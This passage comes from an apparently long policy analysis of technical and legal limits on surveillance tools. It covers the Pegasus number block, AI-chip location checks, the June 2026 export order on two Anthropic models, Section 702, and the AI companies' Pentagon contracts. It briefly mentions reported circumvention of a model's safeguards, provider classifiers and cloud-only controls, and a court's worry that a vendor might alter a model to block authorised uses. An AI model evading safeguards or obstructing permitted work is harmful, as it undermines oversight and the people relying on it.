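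The blackout probably did not keep such pictures from Iran. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. A Washington Post investigation in May found that Iranian attacks had hit 15 American military sites in the Gulf and damaged at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, explains that the reporters worked from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free European ones. The newspaper had to rely on pictures from one of the warring parties because American companies had stopped selling theirs. This evidence does not show which images Iran used to choose targets, or when it obtained them.

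From July, the EU also delayed the release of its own satellite images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours, reportedly after an American diplomatic request (InternetUA, *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США*, 2026). A day's delay hinders someone targeting a moving ship much more than it hinders an archaeologist. A government can therefore sometimes persuade a rival supplier to join a limit, although the Chinese companies had no reason to agree.

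### Number blocks in spyware

Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, comes closest to what the lawmaker wants, because it restricts who can be watched. NSO has said for years that its customers cannot use Pegasus on phone numbers that begin with +1, the American country code. Israel insisted on the block to avoid angering an ally, according to 9to5Mac.

The block was a setting that NSO could change. The FBI tested Pegasus in 2019, and NSO prepared a version for it called Phantom that could attack any American number. Techdirt's *In 2019, The FBI Took NSO Malware For A Spin* reports that Israel granted a special licence for Phantom. NSO could offer it only to US government agencies. NSO's lawyer later confirmed in court, during WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company, that a specially configured version had been the "single exception" to the block, according to TechCrunch's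 *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. In July 2021 the FBI told its staff to stop work involving the technology. TechRepublic's *FBI Pegasus Records Expose a Blind Spot in US Spyware Oversight* finds no proof in the bureau's records that it ever used Pegasus in an investigation.

The lawyer's statement comes from an interested party, but it is consistent with the best-known case of Americans hacked with Pegasus. In December 2021 Reuters reported that someone had used Pegasus on the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on matters concerning it. Their phones had foreign numbers. The block may have worked exactly as NSO described and still left them exposed, because it depended on the phone number's prefix rather than the user's nationality. It would also have covered foreigners with American numbers, and phones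 with numbers from Canada and much of the Caribbean, which share the prefix.

NSO's claims about countries are harder to check. In 2018 it told Citizen Lab that Pegasus would not operate outside approved countries. Citizen Lab had looked for traces of infected phones contacting Pegasus servers and found them in 45 countries, including the United States. At least ten Pegasus customers appeared to be spying across borders. The method can put a phone in the wrong country if the phone's traffic passes through a private network or a satellite link, so it doesn't prove that Pegasus infected phones in the United States. The cross-border cases don't necessarily contradict NSO either, because one customer may be approved for several countries. But they show that a country limit, if there was one, did not keep each government's spying within its own borders.

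NSO kept some control over Pegasus after selling it. In October 2021 the Guardian reported that NSO had sent out an update that stopped its foreign customers from targeting British numbers, after learning that Pegasus had probably been used on the former wife of Dubai's ruler and on her lawyers in London. Yet in the WhatsApp case NSO's lawyers repeatedly said that the company does not know what its clients do with Pegasus, according to The Record. The block and the lawyers' claim are compatible, because software can automatically reject numbers with a certain country code without anyone at NSO learning whose phone it is or why a government wants to read it.

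Rival spyware may lack the same block. In 2023 Amnesty International found that someone had posted links to the spyware Predator in public replies to politicians, including members of the US Congress. NSO's block could not have prevented this attempt, though Amnesty did not show that any of the targets' phones were infected.

### Location checks for AI chips

The newest proposal to limit a product by place of use is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress. It would require exporters to have a reliable way of finding out whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country. American rules forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around them. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell controlled Nvidia H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

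One way is to measure how quickly a chip answers a message. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres to the north. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its secret key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

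Congress has softened the requirement as the bill has advanced. Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification within 180 days. By July of that year, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed periodic audits, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year and requires verification only as far as practicable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that its "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could arrange for the chips to be present for the inspection. The amendment to the annual defence bill that Huizenga (2026) offered in June begins with an assessment of the possible mechanisms.

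Industry has disputed whether the checks are feasible, and the Semiconductor Industry Association called them untested in March. But Representative Bill Foster said in an interview that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could build them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new feature, which is a reasonable worry given the history of export-grade encryption. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

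Even if the act passes, it will not make a chip stop working in the wrong country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that prohibits interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that disables a product outside a set area). Officials would learn a chip's location from the checks and would then have to act.

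A chip's location is also a poor guide to the location of the people being watched. A data centre in Malaysia can analyse video from Xinjiang, and its chips would pass every location test. The June amendment refers to illegally "accessed" chips as well as diverted ones, which may be an attempt to cover remote use, but a ping can't reveal who has logged in or what they are looking at.

### When such limits last

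The cases compare as follows:

| Limit | What identified the target | Supplier's control after sale | Substitutes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-grade encryption | Customer's country | None | Foreign and free software | About 1992 to 2000; flaws found in 2015 |
| GPS degradation | Receiver without a military key | Complete | Broadcast corrections | 1990 to 2000, with breaks |
| Images of Israel | Coordinates | Over new images, not those already sold | Foreign satellites from about 2012 | 2 metres from 1998 to 2020, then 0.4 metres |
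| Middle East blackout | Coordinates | Same | Chinese and other images | From March 2026, partly lifted |
| Pegasus number block | Phone prefix | Updates and settings | Other spyware | Years, with one admitted exception |
| Chip location checks (proposed) | Chip's location | Reports only; no off switch | Rented computing, unmarked older chips | Not law in mid-November 2026 |

A plausible rule is that a technical limit lasts only while the target carries a marker that software can read, the supplier stays involved, and rivals can't supply the same thing. Export-grade encryption fits this rule well, since the supplier lost control once the software was downloaded, and foreign programmers supplied strong encryption themselves. With GPS, the supplier's control wasn't enough by itself. The Pentagon could change the signal at any moment, but it couldn't stop a surveyor from measuring the error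 it had added and subtracting it.

The limit on images of Israel is a counterexample. Its marker was perfect and regulators kept control of the American companies, but the limit survived for eight years after French competition arrived. The Pegasus block is another, because it has continued even though other companies sell spyware without one. In both cases, the party that could remove the limit had a reason to keep it whether or not it worked. The American regulator avoided a dispute with an ally by leaving the limit in place, and NSO needed Israel's permission to export.

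The rule therefore has to separate a limit's survival from its effect. A limit can survive as long as someone who controls the product wants to keep it, or as long as nobody bothers to remove it, as happened with the export setting on web servers. Its effect on a determined opponent ends once a substitute is available. After that, the limit mostly burdens people with less money or fewer contacts, such as archaeologists and reporters. These cases are few and probably leave out limits that worked without attracting attention, so the rule is better used as a checklist than as a law.

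The marker also has to be one that the operator can't remove. A Pegasus customer has to give the software a phone number because the attack needs it to reach the phone. A satellite company knows the coordinates because it aimed the camera. A face recognition company that runs its model on its own servers is in a weaker position, since the customer supplies the photograph and can easily delete the record of where it was taken. The company could refuse to search a gallery of American passport photographs if it recognised the gallery, but it couldn't reject a customer's photograph for showing an American, because a face doesn't show nationality.

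## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

A company that runs its model on its own servers usually doesn't know its users' nationality. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, to bar foreign nationals from two new models. The order restricted who could use the models, but not whom they could be used to watch, so an American analyst could still have asked about anyone in the world, while a Canadian analyst could not have used them at all. The episode works as a natural experiment because the government first based access on nationality and then, two weeks later, on organisation.

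### The two letters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

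On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by midnight the company had switched off both models for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

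Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, saying that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff or to the organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick could change the annex at any time. It listed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

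The second letter was workable largely because it dropped the distinction by nationality. Anthropic knew which organisations it had contracts with, and because the exemption included their foreign employees, nobody had to sort staff by citizenship. The first letter was also harder to carry out for other reasons, since it covered the general public and took effect at once. By the time of the second, Anthropic had spent two weeks in talks with the government and had only about a hundred organisations to reconnect.

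The government may also have wanted a complete shutdown. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic had refused. If Sacks is right, the order may have named foreigners mainly because export law applies to foreign people and places. Some observers instead suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

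### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. It takes effect without the public comment period that new regulations normally require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to particular buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a congressional hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications.

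The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. The rule applies to any "foreign person", but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this term does not include lawful residents. Access therefore depended on immigration status as well as nationality. A French citizen in the United States could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card, but not on a tourist visa.

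The letter also restricted where the model could be exported. If using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, the words "any destination worldwide" might have covered use by an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic's statement mentioned only foreign nationals, but under this reading the company would have had to check each user's location as well as their legal status.

Lawyers called the order unprecedented because of its breadth. It applied to foreigners from every country, whatever they were doing, even though one of its two legal grounds was a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for this. The government had also never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.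 The order's other legal ground was a provision of the 2018 export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The order's most important change for surveillance was to treat remote access as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the company transferred no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user receives answers to questions, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

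The government could reply that access gives away part of the model, because a rival can train another model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct some source code from finished software, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished software. Rozenshtein considers another argument, that an answer can itself be controlled technology if it contains what someone needs for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every foreign user only if the company's filters didn't work.

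If the older opinions are right, an American company could host a face recognition model and let a foreign police force upload photographs to it without legally exporting anything. The company could cut off the police at any time, but the government might have no licence to grant or refuse. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when the Anthropic order came out.

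Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to strike the order down. The government withdrew the order a week later, leaving unsettled whether access to the models is an export.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Anthropic said it shut off access for all customers because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An ordinary account gives a provider an email address, an IP address and perhaps a phone number and a payment card. These suggest where someone lives or is connecting from, but they may not distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from her American roommate.

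To identify foreign nationals, a provider would have to collect documents from its users. A passport can prove American citizenship and a green card can prove permanent residence, but a driving licence proves neither, because states also issue licences to foreigners. The provider would then have to check that the document was genuine and that its owner was the person typing. If people shared accounts, it would have to repeat the second check each time someone used the account. Americans would also have to hand over identity documents, even though the order did not bar them from using the product.

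Business customers would be even harder to check. Many reach a model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. When a bank employee asks the bank's own assistant a question, Anthropic may see only the bank's account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might need controls on internal tools, automated agents and any other system that passes requests to a restricted model. Each business would have to check its employees and contractors, and Anthropic would have to trust the results.

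Nationality checks are possible for a known workforce. Arms manufacturers already keep some foreign employees away from controlled designs, but they know who works for them and can plan the separation before a project starts. Anthropic had only a few hours to act, and its product was, by its own description, available to hundreds of millions of people. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company could apply for licences through a government website, but that would hardly have worked for individual members of the public. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for users willing to prove their status. The episode is therefore good evidence about sudden orders, but much weaker evidence about whether a provider could ever check nationality.

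Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. The shutdown drew attention to the order, but this doesn't show that the company had a workable way to limit access to Americans.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff on temporary work visas, though not to those with green cards. Rozenshtein pointed out that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem the government was worried about. An order covering only the weights would still have affected these employees, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights. The second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, four days before the government withdrew the order.

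Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint. The company shut off access in an evening, but it had no way to decide whom to let through. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues, by contrast, that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse where an inspector can count serial numbers.

A limit on the people being watched would be harder for a provider to apply than a limit on users. A user has an account, and the company can demand a passport before answering. The people in an uploaded photograph or a batch of messages have no account and probably don't know that anyone is analysing them. The provider would have to take its customer's word for those people's legal status, because private companies generally can't search the government records that show it.

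### What changed before the order ended

None of the changes Anthropic describes checks users' nationality. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, share information about misuse quickly, and contribute staff and computing power to joint research.

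The government gave few details of its reasons. Lutnick's withdrawal notice referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach forbidden users. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked what criteria would end the restriction and whether other available models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic's tests suggest that other models did have it, since several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, foreign nationals barred from the two models could still get the capability that prompted the order from other models.

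### Rules based on country and ownership

AI companies had restricted access by location for years before the order. They publish lists of supported countries and turn away users who appear to be elsewhere. This takes much less information than a nationality check, because an internet address, a phone number and a payment card all give some indication of location. But users can get around the restriction by routing their connection through another country or buying access from a reseller.

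Anthropic does not sell its models in China, yet it has repeatedly accused foreign AI companies such as DeepSeek of querying them on a large scale to copy their abilities, as Harvard Law Review notes. If the accusations are right, the sales restriction did not stop companies with the money and skill to get around it. It may still stop many ordinary users, who would not appear in such reports.

Ownership limits are meant to catch companies that operate from a permitted country on behalf of a forbidden one. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse any company more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, wherever the company was based. A provider can check a company's ownership more easily than an individual's citizenship, since companies have registration records and sign contracts. However, owners can use intermediaries to hide their stake.

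Other providers appear to be less strict. *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries* (Combs, 2026) covers a July report that Google and OpenAI were selling AI services to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The sales may have been legal, because a listing doesn't always extend to a company's subsidiaries, and Google defended its safeguards. Ownership can also be too narrow a test. During the June dispute, American officials worried that one of Anthropic's partners was too closely linked to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor, and a rule about Chinese ownership might well not have covered it.

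### Later rules

The government has not publicly issued another order of this kind. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists nothing after the withdrawal on 30 June. But officials have kept the option open. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

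The government has also obtained restrictions without an order. On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that the government had requested the limited release. Access was again restricted to a list of organisations, which a provider can apply without finding out anyone's nationality.

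The main new regulation covers computing power. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced AI chips could still rent them in other countries and use them over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold them this access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap.

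Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Operators have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, but they don't have to check the nationality of each person who logs in.

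Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at the processing power of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a level aimed at companies that train or run very large models. A surveillance company could run face recognition on far fewer chips and might stay below the limit. The rule also formally removed the control-list entry for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, so the list now restricts the chips but not the weights of a general model.

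This rule would have covered some arrangements that a chip's location can't reveal, such as a Chinese company using a data centre in Malaysia. But it still depends on who owns the customer. A British company could rent the same chips to identify people in any country, and the nationality of the people in its video would not affect whether the data centre needed a licence.

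## Contracts and surveillance laws that protect one population

A government can forbid the use of a surveillance tool on certain people without changing what the tool can do. American intelligence law has long worked this way, and in 2026 AI companies and the Pentagon fought over similar wording in their contracts. These rules concern who is watched, unlike the June access order, which concerned who could use a model.

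The best-documented example is Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets American agencies obtain the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American phone, internet and cloud companies without a separate court order for each person.

### How analysts choose a target

Suppose an analyst at the NSA wants to read the email of an arms dealer in Istanbul. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, describes the process:

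1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court what kinds of information the agencies want. The court reviews this request along with the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling messages and searching them. So far it has approved four topics: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking.
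2. The analyst picks a selector, such as the dealer's email address. The analyst then writes down the facts suggesting that its user is not a U.S. person, is outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or send information on one of those topics.
3. The government has the email company hand over the messages to and from that address.
4. Justice Department lawyers later review the analyst's decision.

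An email address doesn't reveal its owner's citizenship or location, so the analyst has to infer both from other information and can be wrong.

The rule depends on both legal status and location. An agency can't use Section 702 to target an American tourist in Marseille, because she is a U.S. person, or a Brazilian student in Boston, because he is in the United States. It can target a French citizen in Marseille if she is likely to have relevant information.

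The government generally needs an individual court order to target a U.S. person anywhere or a foreigner inside the country. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. In 2025 the agencies had about 606 targets under such orders, 49 of them U.S. persons. They had 349,823 targets under Section 702, 20 percent more than in 2024. The Section 702 figure counts each phone number or email address separately unless analysts have linked it to a known target, so the number of people may be lower.

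### What happens to Americans' messages

If the arms dealer writes to a cousin in Detroit, the agency gets the cousin's replies too. Officials call this incidental collection, and it is lawful. The agencies then follow minimization procedures, which limit how they keep, use and share information about Americans. An NSA report on the dealer would normally refer to the cousin as "a named U.S. person". Another agency can ask for the name if it needs it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts on American infrastructure.

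The cousin's messages also stay in a database that analysts can search for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Any search, whether about an American or a foreigner, must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. Before searching for a U.S. person, FBI agents must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer.

The FBI now runs far fewer of these searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official and advocacy documents, cites FBI figures of 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the drop to technical controls, policy and agents' caution. One control now excludes Section 702 data from searches by default, so agents must choose to include it. The FBI could still search the database for any American, so the fall of about 94 percent from 2022 to 2025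 is good evidence that rules about use can change an agency's behavior without limiting its capabilities.

The exact numbers are less reliable. If a single term in a batch of 50 concerns a U.S. person, the FBI counts all 50, which inflates the total. But the court may have found searches that the agencies weren't counting. CyberScoop reports that the court objected to the programme's filtering systems in its March 2026 opinion and held that using one to look for information on Americans counts as a search. The administration plans to appeal. The government had not published the opinion by early December, so outsiders can't tell how many such searches there were.

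That ruling matters for AI because many search rules depend on the terms an analyst enters. An analyst could ask a language model to find every message about a planned arms shipment without entering anyone's name or number, and the results might include the cousin's emails. It isn't clear whether the FBI's approval rule would cover such a request. EPIC (2026), which wants stronger reforms, warns that the government wants to use AI on Americans' information from Section 702 and from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data.

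### What oversight counts as an error

When the agencies identify a violation, they must report it to the court and to Congress, whatever the nationality of the person affected. Violations include improper searches and targeting a foreigner abroad without enough reason to expect useful information. The court can restrict the programme or order an agency to delete data.

Collecting the Detroit cousin's emails is not a violation, provided the analyst had good grounds for targeting the dealer. An agency could therefore go a year without an error and still collect a great many Americans' messages. ODNI publishes counts of searches and of the identities the agencies share, but these don't show how many Americans' messages the agencies hold. A low error rate shows that analysts mostly followed the procedures, but it is weak evidence of how well the programme avoids collecting Americans' messages.

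The court enforces the distinction between populations when it reviews the procedures. Under the law, information about a foreigner need only "relate to" national security or another listed purpose, while information about a U.S. person must be "necessary" to that purpose. In February 2025 the court refused to approve the drug-trafficking programme because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter test. It approved an amended version in April.

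American law also gives foreigners some privacy protection. A 2022 presidential order requires safeguards for personal information regardless of nationality and lets people in approved countries file complaints. These safeguards are weaker than requiring a court order for each target.

### A lapsed law still in force

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain in force until they expire and that companies must still comply with them. The latest approval lasts until 17 March 2027.

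In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) cites the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. That figure suggests the programme is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much of the value depends on searching for Americans without a warrant.

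Some members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office, perhaps through the annual defence bill. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill and want agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' private messages. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, thinks reform has never been closer (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

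*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that a warrant rule would protect only U.S. persons. Letting Section 702 expire would do much more to protect foreigners. Once the current approval runs out, the government would generally need an individual order, with probable cause, to get a foreigner's messages from an American company. In 2025 it had nearly 580 times as many targets under Section 702 as under individual orders, so it would probably have to drop most of the Section 702 targets or find another method. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to look for alternatives, including a possible executive order.

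### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The contract dispute began with a similar distinction, a ban on mass surveillance that covered Americans but not foreigners. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

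In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to add "any lawful use" wording to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and on 26 February the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the military to dangers such as sabotage or spying. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

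The two sides agreed, at least publicly, that the military should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, called such surveillance illegal and said the department had "no interest" in it. Officials objected to letting a company decide how the military may use a tool the military depends on. Under the officials' wording, Congress and the courts would set the limits.

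Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on how the government reads the law. Some monitoring that many people would call mass surveillance may be legal, such as buying Americans' location records from a data broker and having a model analyse them. If legality is the only limit, the government can do this until a court or Congress stops it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, stressed how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

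Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts under different laws, with different results so far. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. In the majority's view, the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

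In the Californian case, a federal judge found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, but that ruling concerned a separate label under another law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

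The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so it won't settle whether a ban on surveilling Americans would work. But the dispute has shown that such bans have a practical weakness, because a government can look for another supplier.

### What OpenAI's contract protects

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal, and published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", but it requires the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law and bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". It also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control.

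Critics pointed out that data for sale might not count as "private information". Axios' *Scoop* explains that the original wording could have let the Pentagon use location records, web browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to rework the contract, and the company published an amendment on 2 March. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and extends the ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired" personal information.

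Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the added wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI says its contract offers better guarantees than Anthropic's original one. OpenAI also opposed the supply chain label and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

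The amendment closes the most obvious gap, but three of its words leave room for argument:

- "Intentionally" may exclude Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. If an analyst gives the model the arms dealer's inbox, it will read the cousin's emails too, and the Pentagon could say that it was not deliberately monitoring the cousin.
- "Domestic" may exclude the American tourist in Marseille. The sentence about deliberate tracking doesn't repeat the word, but it only explains the limit that contains it.
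- "U.S. persons" excludes the Brazilian student in Boston. Other laws that the contract cites, including the Fourth Amendment, may still protect him.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use its services without a new agreement. This restricts who conducts the surveillance, and is probably the easiest of the limits to apply because a company knows which agencies have accounts. But it wouldn't necessarily stop another part of the military from giving the model material the NSA had collected.

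OpenAI argues that the contract ties the Pentagon to surveillance law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The company could also end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but both protections help only if the company finds out about a violation.

### What a provider can check

OpenAI has three ways of finding out whether the Pentagon uses its models for forbidden purposes. The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, so it doesn't receive the weights and can't fine-tune away the models' refusals. OpenAI runs classifiers that scan requests or answers for forbidden uses, and it can update the classifiers. It also has engineers and safety researchers with security clearance, who can work with the military on classified projects.

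These give OpenAI far more control than a company has after delivering a model. They work well for enforcing some limits. A company can see when an unapproved agency tries to log in, and a cloud-only model is hard to use in a drone that must work offline.

Recognising surveillance is much easier than identifying whose data a customer is using. Suppose an analyst uploads 10,000 Spanish-language messages and asks which writers are organising a protest. A classifier can probably recognise this as large-scale monitoring of private conversations. American phone numbers or a mention of a Miami street might suggest that the writers live in the United States, but those clues don't establish the writers' legal status, and the analyst can remove them before uploading the file. Training the model to refuse requests about Americans wouldn't help much, because refusals that depend on who is named fail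 when the request names nobody.

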